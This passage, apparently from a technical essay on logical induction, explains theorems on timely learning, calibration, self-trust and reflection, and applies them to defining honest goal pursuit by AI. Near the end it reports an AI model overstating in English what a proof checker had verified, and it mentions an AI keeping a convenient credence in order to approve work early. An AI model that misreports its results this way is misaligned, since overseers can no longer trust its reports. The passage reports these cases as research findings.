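If the first or second failed, a trader could wait until the deductive process had settled A and then buy or sell one share a day, like the trader who buys "1+1=2" at 50 cents. For the sum rule, suppose the prices settle at 30 cents for A, 40 cents for B and 60 cents for "A or B". Each day the trader sells a share of A and a share of B for a total of 70 cents and buys a share of "A or B" for 60. Once the deductive process has ruled out the worlds in which A and B are both true, these shares cancel out in every open world, and the trader keeps 10 cents a day. The trader has to start after the proof has appeared and the prices have nearly settled, but the right starting day can be written into its program.

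In the limit, then, the agent fully meets the old standard of coherence, including logical omniscience. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that had credence 0 in every sentence until a proof appeared and credence 1 afterwards would also end up certain of every theorem, without learning anything beyond what the deductive process had already proved. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention an algorithm, published by Abram Demski in 2012, whose credences are fully coherent in the limit. They value their own criterion most for making the agent's credences reasonable long before the proofs arrive.

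### Learning ahead of the proofs

Suppose a program, prg, takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer to run as n grows. Suppose also that the axioms don't prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2 for every n. They still prove "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for any particular n, because one can run the program and check. Writing that sentence down takes almost no time, however long the program would take to run.

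The theorem that covers this case is called provability induction. Let A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on be theorems that an efficient program can list, in the sense that it writes out the nth one in a number of steps polynomial in n. Then

P_n(A_n) approaches 1 as n grows.

If the list contains refutable sentences instead, P_n(A_n) approaches 0. Suppose the deductive process needs 2^n days to run prg on the number n. On day 50, it is still more than a quadrillion days from settling the 50th sentence. Once n is large enough, the agent is still nearly certain of the nth sentence by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues call such credences *timely*.

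If the theorem failed, P_n(A_n) would drop below 1 − e infinitely often for some margin e. A trader could wait for such a day, buy one share of that day's sentence, hold it until the proof appeared, and then look for the next sentence priced below 1 − e. Because it holds at most one share at a time, it never risks more than a dollar. It makes at least e on each share, so its profits grow without limit.

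This trader can be very slow. If it buys on day 10, it waits until day 1,024 for the proof. If it buys again immediately, it has to wait until day 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits. The argument still works because exploitation has no deadline, but it gives no useful estimate of when the agent will have learned the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader to make the proof easy and note that a cleverer one could profit sooner.

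"Logical Induction" compares this to the work of the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas, often without proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. After enough had held up, Hardy could reasonably trust a new one whose proof was far beyond him. Ramanujan corresponds to the efficient program that lists the theorems, and Hardy to the agent's credences.

The choice of day n for the nth sentence makes little difference. The even-numbered sentences form an efficient list of their own, and so do the odd-numbered ones. The agent must learn both lists at one sentence a day, which amounts to two a day from the original list. By the same reasoning, it must learn n² sentences by day n, or any other polynomial number. A further result, persistence of knowledge, implies that the agent doesn't lose what it has learned. For large n, its credence in the nth theorem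 is close to 1 from day n onward.

Provability induction doesn't cover the claims "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2", because some are true and some false, and there may be no quick way to tell which. But exactly one of the three is true for each n, and the agent learns this in a timely way too. The sum of its credences in them on day n approaches 1. If the prices kept adding up to 1.20 dollars, a trader could sell one share of each claim, pay out 1 dollar when the deductive process settled which claim was true, and keep 20 cents.

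The general theorem covers any linear relation among the truth values of a fixed number of sentences, provided an efficient program can list the relations. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are always true, though it is hard to tell which three. The agent's seven credences soon add up to about 3. As the agent reasons further, it may lower its credence in a sentence it refutes and raise its credence in one that a likely sentence implies, but the total stays near 3. This form of coherence is usable for a limited agent because its credences respect the relations among the sentences before it knows which of them are true.

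These theorems apply to questions an AI might face when checking software. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that if an efficient procedure lists only programs that halt, the agent learns to expect each of them to halt, even if it could never run them to the end. If the procedure lists only programs that never halt, the agent learns not to expect the nth one to halt within f(n) steps, for any computable function f, however fast f grows. It need not become certain that they run forever. Some programs never halt although the axioms can't prove it, and the agent always keeps some credence that these will halt.

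### Sentences that nobody can settle

By a theorem called non-dogmatism, the agent's limiting credence in A, written P_∞(A), is less than 1 if the axioms don't prove A and greater than 0 if they don't refute it.

A trader that buys one share a day exploits an agent whose price halves every day, but not one whose price falls slowly towards 0. If the price is 1/n dollars on day n, the trader has spent about 14 dollars after a million days, and its spending grows without limit. The trader in the proof instead buys one share when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another when it is below 1/8, and so on. It spends less than a dollar in total, while the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Since the deductive process never refutes A, there is always an open world in which A is true and every share is worth a dollar, so the trader exploits the agent.

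The argument depends on valuing shares in open worlds. If a share paid out only when the deductive process proved its sentence, then, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* observes, its price would be a forecast of whether a proof will appear. For a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the prices of the sentence and its negation could then both go to 0. Open worlds prevent this because each one makes either the sentence or its negation true.

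Non-dogmatism keeps the agent from becoming certain of some true general claims. The agent's credence that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2 approaches 1 as it moves down the list, but the axioms don't prove that prg *always* outputs 0, 1 or 2. The agent's limiting credence in that general claim therefore stays below 1, even though every instance turns out true. Gaifman wanted a good reasoner to become certain of a universal claim as it works through all the examples. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their agent doesn't do this, since no computable method whose credences are coherent in the limit can do it for every such claim.

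How much credence an open sentence keeps depends on how complicated it is. If k is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out A (under a suitable way of encoding programs), and the axioms don't refute A, then

P_∞(A) ≥ C × 2^(−k),

where C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. Ten extra bits of complexity lower this floor by a factor of 1,024. The floor is not much use for an infinite list of claims, such as the axioms of standard set theory. If the agent gave each axiom an independent credence of 1/2, its credence that they all hold would be 0. A stronger theorem excludes this. For any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, the agent's limiting credence that all of them hold together is above 0.

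These results apply only in the limit, so on any one day the agent may be certain of something without a proof, as long as it doesn't stay certain forever.

No one can calculate in advance how long prices will take to converge. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then determine whether any sentence A is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a day on which A's price is too low for a theorem by then. If A is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so such a day eventually comes. But when the axioms can describe computer programs, no program can do this for every sentence. So for any computable bound, some theorem takes longer to gain the agent's confidence. *AI Research Considerations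 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory lacks effective estimates of how much computation a task will need.

### Calibration and how to cheat at it

Provability induction covers cases where a pattern exists. We also want to know that when the agent acts as if there is a pattern, there is one. The usual test is calibration. About 80 percent of the statements to which a forecaster gives a credence of 80 percent should be true.

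The recurring calibration theorem gives the agent a version of this. It applies to an efficient list of sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute, and a range of credences, such as 79 to 81 percent. A sentence counts if its price on its own day falls in this range, with partial weight near the edges so that the selection depends continuously on the price. If the total weight is infinite and the share of true sentences among those selected converges, it converges to a number between 79 and 81 percent. If the share keeps moving, the theorem guarantees only that it comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often, and it could be far outside the range for most of the time in between.

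Calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent credence to each of 500 difficult statements, and only 300 of them are true. To repair the record, the forecaster finds 500 obviously true statements and gives them 80 percent as well. Now 800 of the 1,000 statements are true, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts for the difficult statements are no better, and the obviously true statements should have received credences near 100 percent.

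To catch this, one has to look at the two groups separately. Let w_i be a weight between 0 and 1 for the sentence A_i, and let t_i be 1 if A_i is true and 0 if it is false. The agent's bias up to day n is

the sum, over i up to n, of w_i × (P_i(A_i) − t_i), divided by the sum of the weights w_i.

The cheating forecaster has a bias of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 when the difficult statements have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, and a bias of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 when the weights are reversed. A trader that can tell the groups apart could sell shares of the difficult statements and buy shares of the easy ones, both at 80 cents.

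The recurring unbiasedness theorem covers every such selection. The weights may come from any efficient rule based on the day and the prices so far, provided the weights vary continuously with the prices and sum to infinity. The bias then comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to 0. The calibration theorem is the special case in which the rule selects sentences by their price. The recurring unbiasedness theorem also excludes the forecaster who claims certainty about every coin toss.

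For the proof, suppose that from some day on, the prices of the selected sentences were always too low on average by more than some fixed margin. A trader could buy a small amount of each selected sentence until its purchases added up to one share, wait for the deductive process to settle them all, collect its profit, and start again. This works because the error always has the same sign. If the average error alternated between too low and too high, a trader that kept buying would lose on some runs what it had made on others, which is why the theorem guarantees so little when the bias doesn't converge.

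Unbiasedness in this sense depends on the agent's record. A logical inductor such as LIA gives more weight to strategies that have done well so far. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) pursues a related standard for an estimator that uses a set of heuristic arguments to estimate a mathematical quantity. The estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This standard applies to what the estimator concludes from its arguments, whereas a logical inductor could meet its own standard without being able to give any argument for a particular credence.

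### A sensible forecaster with a terrible record

Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence called "clusters" to show why calibration theorems need a proviso. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block have the same truth value. Those in block k are true if the digit of pi at position Ack(k, k) is even and false if it is odd. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is already far too long to write out. Someone who can't predict these digits should have a credence of 50 percent in each sentence.

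Suppose the tenth block, which has a billion sentences, turns out to be true. The nine earlier blocks contain only 111,111,111 sentences, so at least 90 percent of all the sentences so far are true. The forecaster gave every one of them 50 percent. If the eleventh block is false, then by its end at most 10 percent of the sentences so far are true, and the forecaster seems far too optimistic. The share of true sentences keeps swinging like this forever. On each swing it passes through 50 percent, in this case about a billion sentences into the eleventh block, and the forecaster briefly looks well calibrated, which is all the theorem guarantees.

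The forecaster has done nothing wrong, and a trader can't get rich from these prices at limited risk. If the trader buys a share of every sentence in the tenth block at 50 cents, it makes 500 million dollars, but the same strategy loses 5 billion on the eleventh. If it stakes the same small sum on each block, it is in effect betting on a fair coin, and it can lose any amount in a long enough run of bad luck.

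Garrabrant and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of asking for the forecaster's credence in each sentence *given* how the earlier ones turned out, even though whoever knows the first sentence of a block knows the rest. They reject it because an agent that has to act needs a credence in the sentence itself. By the 30th sentence, the earlier ones could have turned out in 2^29 ways, which is more than 500 million. To recover an unconditional credence from the conditional ones, the agent would have to add up that many small errors.

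The problem arises because the forecaster has to price a billion sentences before finding out whether any of them is true. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show that when there is no limit on such delays, even an optimal forecaster's average regret (how much worse it does than some rival in hindsight) may not go to zero. In the clusters example, a rival who always says "true" has an average squared error of at most 0.1 at the end of the tenth block, while the sensible forecaster has 0.25. The rival does better because it was lucky on one very large block, not because it was better informed. The paper's remedy is to judge forecasters on a sparse selection of their forecasts, spaced so that the outcomes are independent.

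The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback applies this idea to logical inductors. It gives weight only to the sentences that come up on a sparse series of days, f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, with f(n) always later than day n. Computing f(n) must take a number of steps at most polynomial in f(n). Feedback is good if a program can find out whether the sentence from day f(n) is true in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n+1), so that the answer is available when the next chosen sentence comes up. Under these conditions the bias converges to 0, whether or not the share of true sentences converges, and the guarantee is no longer limited to certain days.

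The proof of this theorem uses a trader that bets a small, fixed fraction of its wealth. It buys shares of each chosen day's sentence and sells them on the next chosen day. By then a program can work out whether the sentence is true, so the agent must already have moved the price close to 0 or 1, or other traders would profit. Suppose the agent keeps pricing the chosen sentences at 50 cents although 60 percent of them are true. For every dollar it has, the trader buys a tenth of a share, so its wealth rises by about 5 percent when the sentence is true and falls by about 5 percent when it is false. After 1,000 rounds with 600 true sentences, it has more than 6,000 times its starting wealth. It can never lose more than it started with, because it only bets part of what it has left.

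To get good feedback on clusters, one would choose a single sentence from one block, then wait until a computer could have found that block's digit before choosing another sentence. This skips almost every sentence in the sequence. The agent's average error on the chosen sentences must go to zero.

### Digits that look random

Most people would give a 10 percent chance that a remote digit of pi is a 7. The results so far don't imply this answer, because unbiasedness only constrains averages. An agent could be unbiased on a particular selection of digits by giving 5 percent to half of them and 15 percent to the other half. To determine the individual credences, we also need the fact that nothing distinguishes one digit from another.

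The digits of pi are fixed, so Garrabrant and colleagues define randomness relative to the reasoner. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences converges to p on every selection that an efficient rule can make, including rules that look at the agent's prices. They prove that if an efficient list of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, and the axioms settle each sentence, then the agent's price P_n(A_n) approaches p.

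The trader buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high. Suppose the agent keeps returning to a price of 6 cents for sentences that are true 10 percent of the time. The trader's decision to buy is an efficient rule for selecting sentences, so by the definition of pseudorandomness, 10 percent of the sentences it buys are true in the long run. For every 1,000 shares, it spends 60 dollars and receives about 100. To limit its risk, it holds at most one share in sentences that it can't yet confirm as settled. Provability induction is a special case, because the frequency of truth in a list of theorems is 1 whichever theorems are selected.

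The example has to involve very remote digits because an efficient program has time to compute the nth digit of pi by day n. It can therefore list theorems of the form "the nth digit of pi is d" with the correct d filled in. Provability induction then applies, and the agent's credence that the nth digit is a 7 has to approach 0 or 1. For digits like the one at position Ack(n, n), 10 percent is the right credence, as long as no efficient rule can predict them. If the criterion admitted only traders too slow to compute the nth digit by day n, 10 percent could be a reasonable credence for the nth digit too.

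Whether a sequence is pseudorandom therefore depends on which programs exist, even if nobody has thought of them. If a fast formula for the remote digits of pi exists, some trader on LIA's list already uses it, and LIA's credences will eventually reflect it even if no mathematician ever finds it. The 10 percent answer assumes that no such formula exists, which is very plausible but unproven.

An agent can treat the digits as pseudorandom without believing that chance produced them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* counts this as an advantage over earlier models of limited reasoners, which tend to treat the output of a fixed computation as a random event. A logical inductor's credence that a remote digit has a particular value stays near 10 percent only while the inductor can't yet work out the digit. The credence goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process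 has settled the question. Until then, the credences for the ten possible values add up to about 1.

The clusters sequence doesn't count as pseudorandom under this definition, because the share of true sentences never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the theorem by restricting the selections to patient ones, which can place only a limited total weight on the sentences between day n and some later day f(n). If f(n) is late enough for the digits to be known by then, a patient rule can't select a billion sentences from one block. It can select only a few at a time, with the results known before it selects more. If the parities of the remote digits are unpredictable, half of the sentences it selects are true in the long run, and the criterion requires the agent's credence in the nth sentence to approach 50 percent, even though such credences look bad at the end of the tenth block.

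## Self-trust: what the agent believes about its own beliefs

LIA is a computer program, so "LIA's price for A on day 1,000 is above 70 cents" is a statement about the output of a computation, like a statement about a digit of pi. An agent that runs LIA therefore has credences about its own credences, including those it will have later. An assistant needs such credences whenever it chooses between acting now and thinking for another hour, because the choice depends on how much it trusts the conclusion it would reach.

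### What a proof system cannot prove about itself

A reasoner that accepts only proofs can't fully trust itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove their own consistency. Löb's theorem, which Demski and Garrabrant treat as an obstacle to trust between reasoners, extends this limit to individual statements. If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. Axioms that proved all their own proofs sound would prove this conditional for every P, including "0 = 1", and so would prove that 0 = 1.

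An agent with credences can be nearly sure of something it can't prove. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor comes to trust its axioms in this way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the agent's credence on day n that no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as n grows. An algorithm that assumed consistency until it found a contradiction would do this too, but a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent axioms. If an efficient program lists inconsistent sets of axioms, the agent's credence on day n that the nth set is inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find. For Peano arithmetic, its credence that no contradiction ever appears stays strictly between 0 and 1, since the axioms neither prove nor refute that claim.

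### Knowing its own credences

Trusting one's own credences is different from trusting the axioms, and it requires the agent to know what those credences are. The introspection theorem shows that any logical inductor with computable prices learns approximately what its own prices are. Let A_1, A_2, ... be an efficient list of sentences, and take a range of prices such as 60 to 80 cents. If the price of A_n on day n is inside the range by some margin, the agent's credence that it is inside approaches 1 as n grows. If the price is outside by some margin, that credence approaches 0. The margin may itself shrink to zero as n grows.

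Suppose the theorem failed, and on infinitely many days A_n cost 70 cents while the sentence "today's price of A_n is between 60 and 80 cents" cost only 50. The quoted sentence is true, and the deductive process will eventually prove it by running the agent's program. A trader doesn't have to run the program, because its strategy can react to the day's prices. So it can profit from the quoted sentence as it would from any other underpriced theorem. The margin is necessary because the trader's orders must respond continuously to prices, so it has to buy less and less as the price of A_n nears 60 or 80 cents.

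### A sentence about its own price

An agent with credences about its credences also has to price sentences that refer to themselves. For each day n, let C_n be a sentence that is true exactly if the agent's price for C_n on day n is below 80 cents. We can construct such sentences in arithmetic using Gödel's methods. C_n has no correct price, like the earlier sentence C, whose threshold was 50 cents.

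Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of C_n on day n approaches 80 cents, a property they call paradox resistance. If the price were 75 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and gain 25 cents a share once the deductive process had confirmed the price. If it were 85 cents on infinitely many days, the trader could sell and keep the 85 cents. The agent can prevent both trades from profiting only by bringing the price ever closer to 80 cents.

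A trader can't make money by selling C_n only at exactly 80 cents, where it is false, because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price. A trader that sells at 80 cents must also sell at prices slightly below 80, where C_n is true and each share sold loses more than 20 cents. The agent's price ends up so close to 80 that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on. By the recurring unbiasedness theorem, the fraction of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80 percent infinitely often. If traders could foresee that the price would be below 80 cents on, say, 90 percent of days, they would buy at nearly 80 cents and make about 10 cents a share on average.

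Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a situation in which a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how confident you are in the claim "at 10 tomorrow morning, your credence in this claim will be below 80 percent". If you become confident that the claim is true, your credence rises above 80 percent, which makes the claim false. If you become confident that it is false, your credence drops below 80 percent, which makes it true. A sensible person ends up near 80 percent, unsure what the scanner will show.

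### No predictable change of mind

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's general reflection principle requires a current opinion to lie within the range of opinions one might later come to have. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he imagines a weather forecaster who, at 6 in the evening, announces a 50 percent chance of rain. The forecaster's written rules for updating the forecast overnight will bring that figure below 20 percent by 8 in the morning, whatever the new data. The evening forecast is already defective, because it lies outside the range of forecasts the rules can produce by morning.

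A logical inductor meets a more exact condition. Let f(n) be a day later than n, which may be very much later, such as day 2^n. By the theorem called no expected net update,

P_n(A_n) − E_n[P_f(n)(A_n)] approaches 0 as n grows,

where E_n is the agent's expectation on day n. In words, today's credence is already equal to what the agent expects its later credence to be. A credence of 0.3 is compatible with thinking that one will later have a credence of 0.5 or 0.1, each with a chance of one half. It is also compatible with a 30 percent chance of finding a proof and a 70 percent chance of finding a refutation. It isn't compatible with expecting a later credence of 0.6.

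A trader can bet on a number by buying shares in sentences about its value. Let V be the agent's price for A_n on day f(n). On day 100, a trader can buy a hundredth of a share in each of the sentences "V > 0", "V > 0.01", "V > 0.02", up to "V > 0.99". If V turns out to be 0.6, 60 of these sentences are true and the bundle pays 60 cents. The agent's expectation of V is the price of this bundle.

Suppose A_n costs 30 cents and the bundle costs 60. A trader buys a share of A_n, sells the bundle, and is 30 cents ahead. On day f(n), the price of A_n is V by definition, and the price of the bundle is also about V by introspection. The trader sells the share, buys back the bundle for about the same amount, and keeps the 30 cents. The trader makes this profit whether or not A_n is true and whichever way the price moved. An agent that kept making the same mistake would lose without limit. Van Fraassen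 calls such a pair of transactions a double trade, though by 1995 he no longer wanted to base his principle on bets. He thought the forecaster's professional integrity was reason enough to fix the procedures.

### Trusting the later credence

An agent's credence can equal the credence it expects to have later, even if it thinks its later self will be a terrible guide. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which you have a credence of 0.5 in each of two possibilities, a and b. A supposed expert has credence 0.2 in a if a is true, and 0.8 in a if b is true. You expect the expert's credence in a to be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as yours, even though you know that the expert will favour whichever possibility is false.

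The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues excludes this attitude towards one's later credences. Roughly, it is the condition that

credence now in A, given that one's later credence in A will be above p, is at least p.

Suppose the agent has a credence of only 0.1 in A today, but thinks there is a 4 percent chance that its credence will later be above 0.95. Then it must have a credence of at least 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038 that A is true *and* that it will later be this confident. So although the agent thinks A is unlikely, it also thinks that A is probably true if it ever becomes this confident in A.

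The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a weight w. This weight is 0 if the later credence is p or less, rises steadily to 1 as the later credence goes from p to slightly more than p, and stays at 1 from there. If T is 1 when A_n is true and 0 when it is false, then

E_n[T × w] ≥ p × E_n[w],

up to an error that approaches 0 as n grows. Dividing both sides by E_n[w] gives the rough version, which is informative only if the agent sees a real chance of becoming that confident. The proof works backwards from day f(n). On that day the agent knows its own credence and hence w, and if w is above 0, its price for A_n is above p. A bet that pays T × w is then worth at least p × w. If the agent priced the bet lower on day n, a double trade would exploit the difference.

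The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. Let B_n be the sentence "the agent's credence in B_n on day f(n) will be below 0.5". On day n the agent's credence in B_n is about 0.5, so it thinks there is about a 0.5 chance that its credence on day f(n) will be at least 0.5. But B_n is false by definition if that happens, so the agent's credence that both will hold is close to 0. A sharp version of the theorem would require that credence to be at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though the agent could easily refute the claim that both will hold.

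The soft threshold avoids this unreasonable requirement. If the weight rises from 0 to 1 between 0.48 and 0.49, later credences just above and just below 0.5 get full weight. B_n is true in about half of those cases, which meets the required 0.48. If the weight starts to rise at exactly 0.5, the agent expects its later credence to be so close to 0.5 that the weight is almost 0, and the theorem requires almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as the right result. The agent trusts its later credences in general but can still recognize that they will be slightly off on a sentence constructed to make them wrong.

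"Logical Induction" also proves a version in which the weight can be any efficient rule that depends continuously on the later prices. Concentrating the weight in a narrow band around 0.7 makes the result two-sided, so the agent's credence in A, given that its later credence in A will be about 0.7, is about 0.7.

### Reflection, drugs and spaghetti

This is close to a principle that van Fraassen proposed in 1984 under the name Reflection. If Cr_0 is a person's credence now and Cr_1 is the same person's credence later, then

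Cr_0(A, given that Cr_1(A) = r) = r.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects many of the well-known counterexamples to Reflection for human beings. One, from David Christensen, concerns a drug called LSQ that makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it, Reflection requires you to be 99 percent confident now that you will be able to fly. In another, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget tonight's dinner, though you will still remember that you have spaghetti on one evening in ten. Reflection requires you to have a credence of 0.1 now that you are eating spaghetti, even though you can see that you are.

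A bookmaker can use two trades to guarantee a loss for someone who rightly rejects this advice. Before you take LSQ, the bookmaker pays you 1 cent for a bet that pays a dollar if you can fly. Afterwards the bookmaker sells it back to you for 99 cents, so you are certain to lose 98 cents. Briggs argues that such a loss shows self-doubt, not incoherence. You can foresee the loss because you know something true about the drug. A qualified version of Reflection survives, which binds only people who are certain that they will learn true things and revise their credences correctly. Someone who is nearly certain of this should come close to obeying Reflection. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) keeps the principle for learning and adds a backward-looking one for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

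The logical induction criterion assigns blame differently because it applies to the whole sequence of credences. Someone who took the drug LSQ every week would lose 98 cents a week forever and fail the criterion, however sensible their opinions were between doses. A logical inductor can trust its later credences because they are part of the same unexploitable sequence. Its deductive process never withdraws a theorem, and persistence of knowledge keeps it from losing the patterns it has learned. It resembles "Rational Joe", a character Briggs takes from Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock. Joe sometimes misjudges his evidence but expects to err equally in both directions.

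The theorems leave a large gap for a real AI, because they describe what a certain program outputs on day f(n), and a physical machine may stop running that program. Its operators may retrain it, or an intruder may alter its records. An AI that expects such changes has as much reason to discount its later opinions as someone who is about to take LSQ.

### From credences to decisions

Reflection has a further problem even if nothing goes wrong with the later self. The philosopher David Lewis noted it in 1980, and Dorst and colleagues set out to solve it. They call an expert modest if it is uncertain of its own credences. Once you learn a modest expert's exact credences, you know something the expert doesn't, so you shouldn't simply copy them. The paradoxical sentence B_n is an example. On day f(n) the agent can't tell whether its credence is just above or just below 0.5, and anyone who could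 would know whether B_n is true.

Their alternative is total trust, which is the condition Herrmann and colleagues set for a principal to hand over any decision to an agent that shares her payoffs. It covers expectations of any quantity, not only credences in statements. In one of their examples, you give credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three possibilities, and you trust an expert's credences in every statement about them in the threshold sense. A gamble would gain 29 in the first case, lose 3 in the second and lose 13 in the third. The expert would accept it whichever possibility is true, but by your own credences it loses 0.26 on average, so you would not want the expert to choose for you despite that trust.

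Garrabrant and colleagues prove their weighted result for quantities as well as sentences, so in the limit a logical inductor has a soft form of total trust in its later self. Dorst and colleagues' theorem about decisions assumes a finite set of possibilities and exact probabilities, so applying it to logical inductors takes further work. But the theorem suggests that such an agent would willingly postpone a decision if waiting did no harm and left its options unchanged.

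Suppose an AI checks programs for its principal and regularly has a credence of 0.02 that a program will delete a file she needs, but expects that another day of checking would raise this to 0.2 on average. The low credence is convenient because it lets the AI approve the program now. Over a long enough series of programs, a logical inductor has to move to 0.2 before doing the extra work. It can't persistently expect more thought to change its credence in a known direction, though it may still expect to learn a great deal. With a credence of 0.2, for example, it might expect an 80% chance of becoming certain that the program is safe and a 20% chance of becoming certain that it is dangerous.

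### Successors and other agents

Self-trust doesn't extend to an agent with different credences. In the proof, a trader buys from the agent today and sells back to it on day f(n). If the later credence belongs to someone else, the first agent may price the share quite differently on that day, so the trader has no sure profit. This limit is appropriate because the other agent may reason badly. Even two logical inductors with the same source of proofs may disagree forever about a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The same limit applies when an agent replaces its own program with a better one, because the theorem covers only the old program's prices.

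markovial and Bagiński, in *Tiling Agents*, describe the general problem as one of agents that build similar or improved versions of themselves, which then do the same. If each agent relies on proof and all of them share the same axioms, the first would like to prove that whatever its successors conclude is true. Löb's theorem stands in the way. The first agent can't check every conclusion in advance either, because a successor worth building will think of things that its designer did not. *Embedded Agency* calls the study of such trust Vingean reflection.

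*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, treats the problem as practical. A revised system may relax the standards by which it accepts further revisions, so guarantees established for one version have to be checked again for the next. Revisions can also change a system's goals, and the self-trust result covers only beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if a principal is willing to delegate every decision to an agent whose values may differ from hers, she must come to share its preferences among actions once she learns its beliefs and values. They find delegation much easier to justify for a limited range of decisions. For example, someone may sensibly let a forecaster decide all bets on rain, even while thinking the forecaster too cautious.

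Some researchers are trying to extend the theory of logical induction to these cases. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved that, under assumptions that include logical omniscience, an agent that follows updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. Such an agent judges each action by its original beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces logical omniscience with a single condition on an inductor. It also relaxes another of the theorem's assumptions, allowing a gap that disappears on average as the agent learns.

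In 2026 Demski and Anson Berns began to model when one logical inductor can justifiably trust another. The first represents humanity's scientific and philosophical progress, and the second represents the progress of AI. Demski describes the project in *what comes with cheap math*. Their criterion of trustworthiness translates the results of Dorst and colleagues into logical induction, and they are using it to test specific proposals for building a trustworthy AI. Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the mathematics, with the proof checker Lean to verify it. Demski several times found large gaps between what the AI claimed in English and what Lean had verified, and notes that Lean can't distinguish a good model of the world from a bad one. Their model of trust also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, in which an AI's forecast is accurate because people acted on it.

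## Defining honest trying by unexploitable expectations

An AI that tries to serve its principal picks the action with the highest expected utility, but almost any action passes that test if nothing constrains the AI's expectations. The logical induction criterion can supply that constraint, which gives a definition of honest trying. Neither Christiano nor Garrabrant and colleagues proposed this combination. But Garrabrant and colleagues did want to use logical inductors to pose and solve new problems in AI alignment, because they thought the existing tools for reasoning about goal pursuit were underdeveloped for agents with limited computing power.

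### From credences to expected utilities

A credence answers a yes-or-no question, while utility comes in amounts. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define every expectation as the price of a bundle of shares, as with the agent's later price. Let X be a quantity that, according to the axioms, has exactly one value between 0 and 1. It could be the output of a computation that nobody has finished. On day n, the agent's expectation of X is

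E_n[X] = (1/n) × the sum, for i from 0 to n − 1, of P_n("X > i/n").

If the agent already knows that X is 0.62, its expectation on day 10 is 0.7, because the bundle has only ten sentences. By day 100 the expectation is 0.62. The rounding error on day n is at most 1/n, and a finer grid makes no difference in the limit.

These expectations behave much as the credences do. If Z is provably the average of X and Y, then the expectation of Z approaches the average of the expectations of X and Y. If X is 1 when a sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the expectation of X approaches the agent's credence in the sentence. The theorem on recurring unbiasedness also holds for expectations.

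Now let the quantity be U(a), which measures how good action a would be for the principal. Any bounded utility can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent's language must be able to express sentences such as "U(a) > 0.3", which requires some formal description of what the principal wants. On the de dicto reading, the description might be "the score she would give this outcome if she understood it fully", and the AI can be quite unsure what that score is. The definition here takes U as given, although finding a good description is a large problem in itself. Christiano thought the phrase "what the principal wants" was even more problematic than the word "trying".

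### Trying, and trying honestly

On day n, the AI *tries* to serve its principal if it chooses an action a for which

E_n[U(a)] ≥ E_n[U(b)] − e, for every available action b,

where e is a small tolerance. The AI needs some tolerance because comparing many actions exactly takes time, and the expectations are themselves only approximate.

It tries *honestly* if, in addition, its prices meet the logical induction criterion relative to the source of proofs and observations it learns from, and it uses those same prices both to choose its actions and to decide what to tell its principal.

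Without the second requirement, an AI could maintain an impeccable list of credences that has no influence on its behaviour and act on something else. We also can't find out which expectations guide an AI by looking at what its developers trained it to do. Christiano warned against equating a system's motives with its training objective, and pointed out that natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness although most people don't aim at it. How to read credences off a real system is a separate, empirical question.

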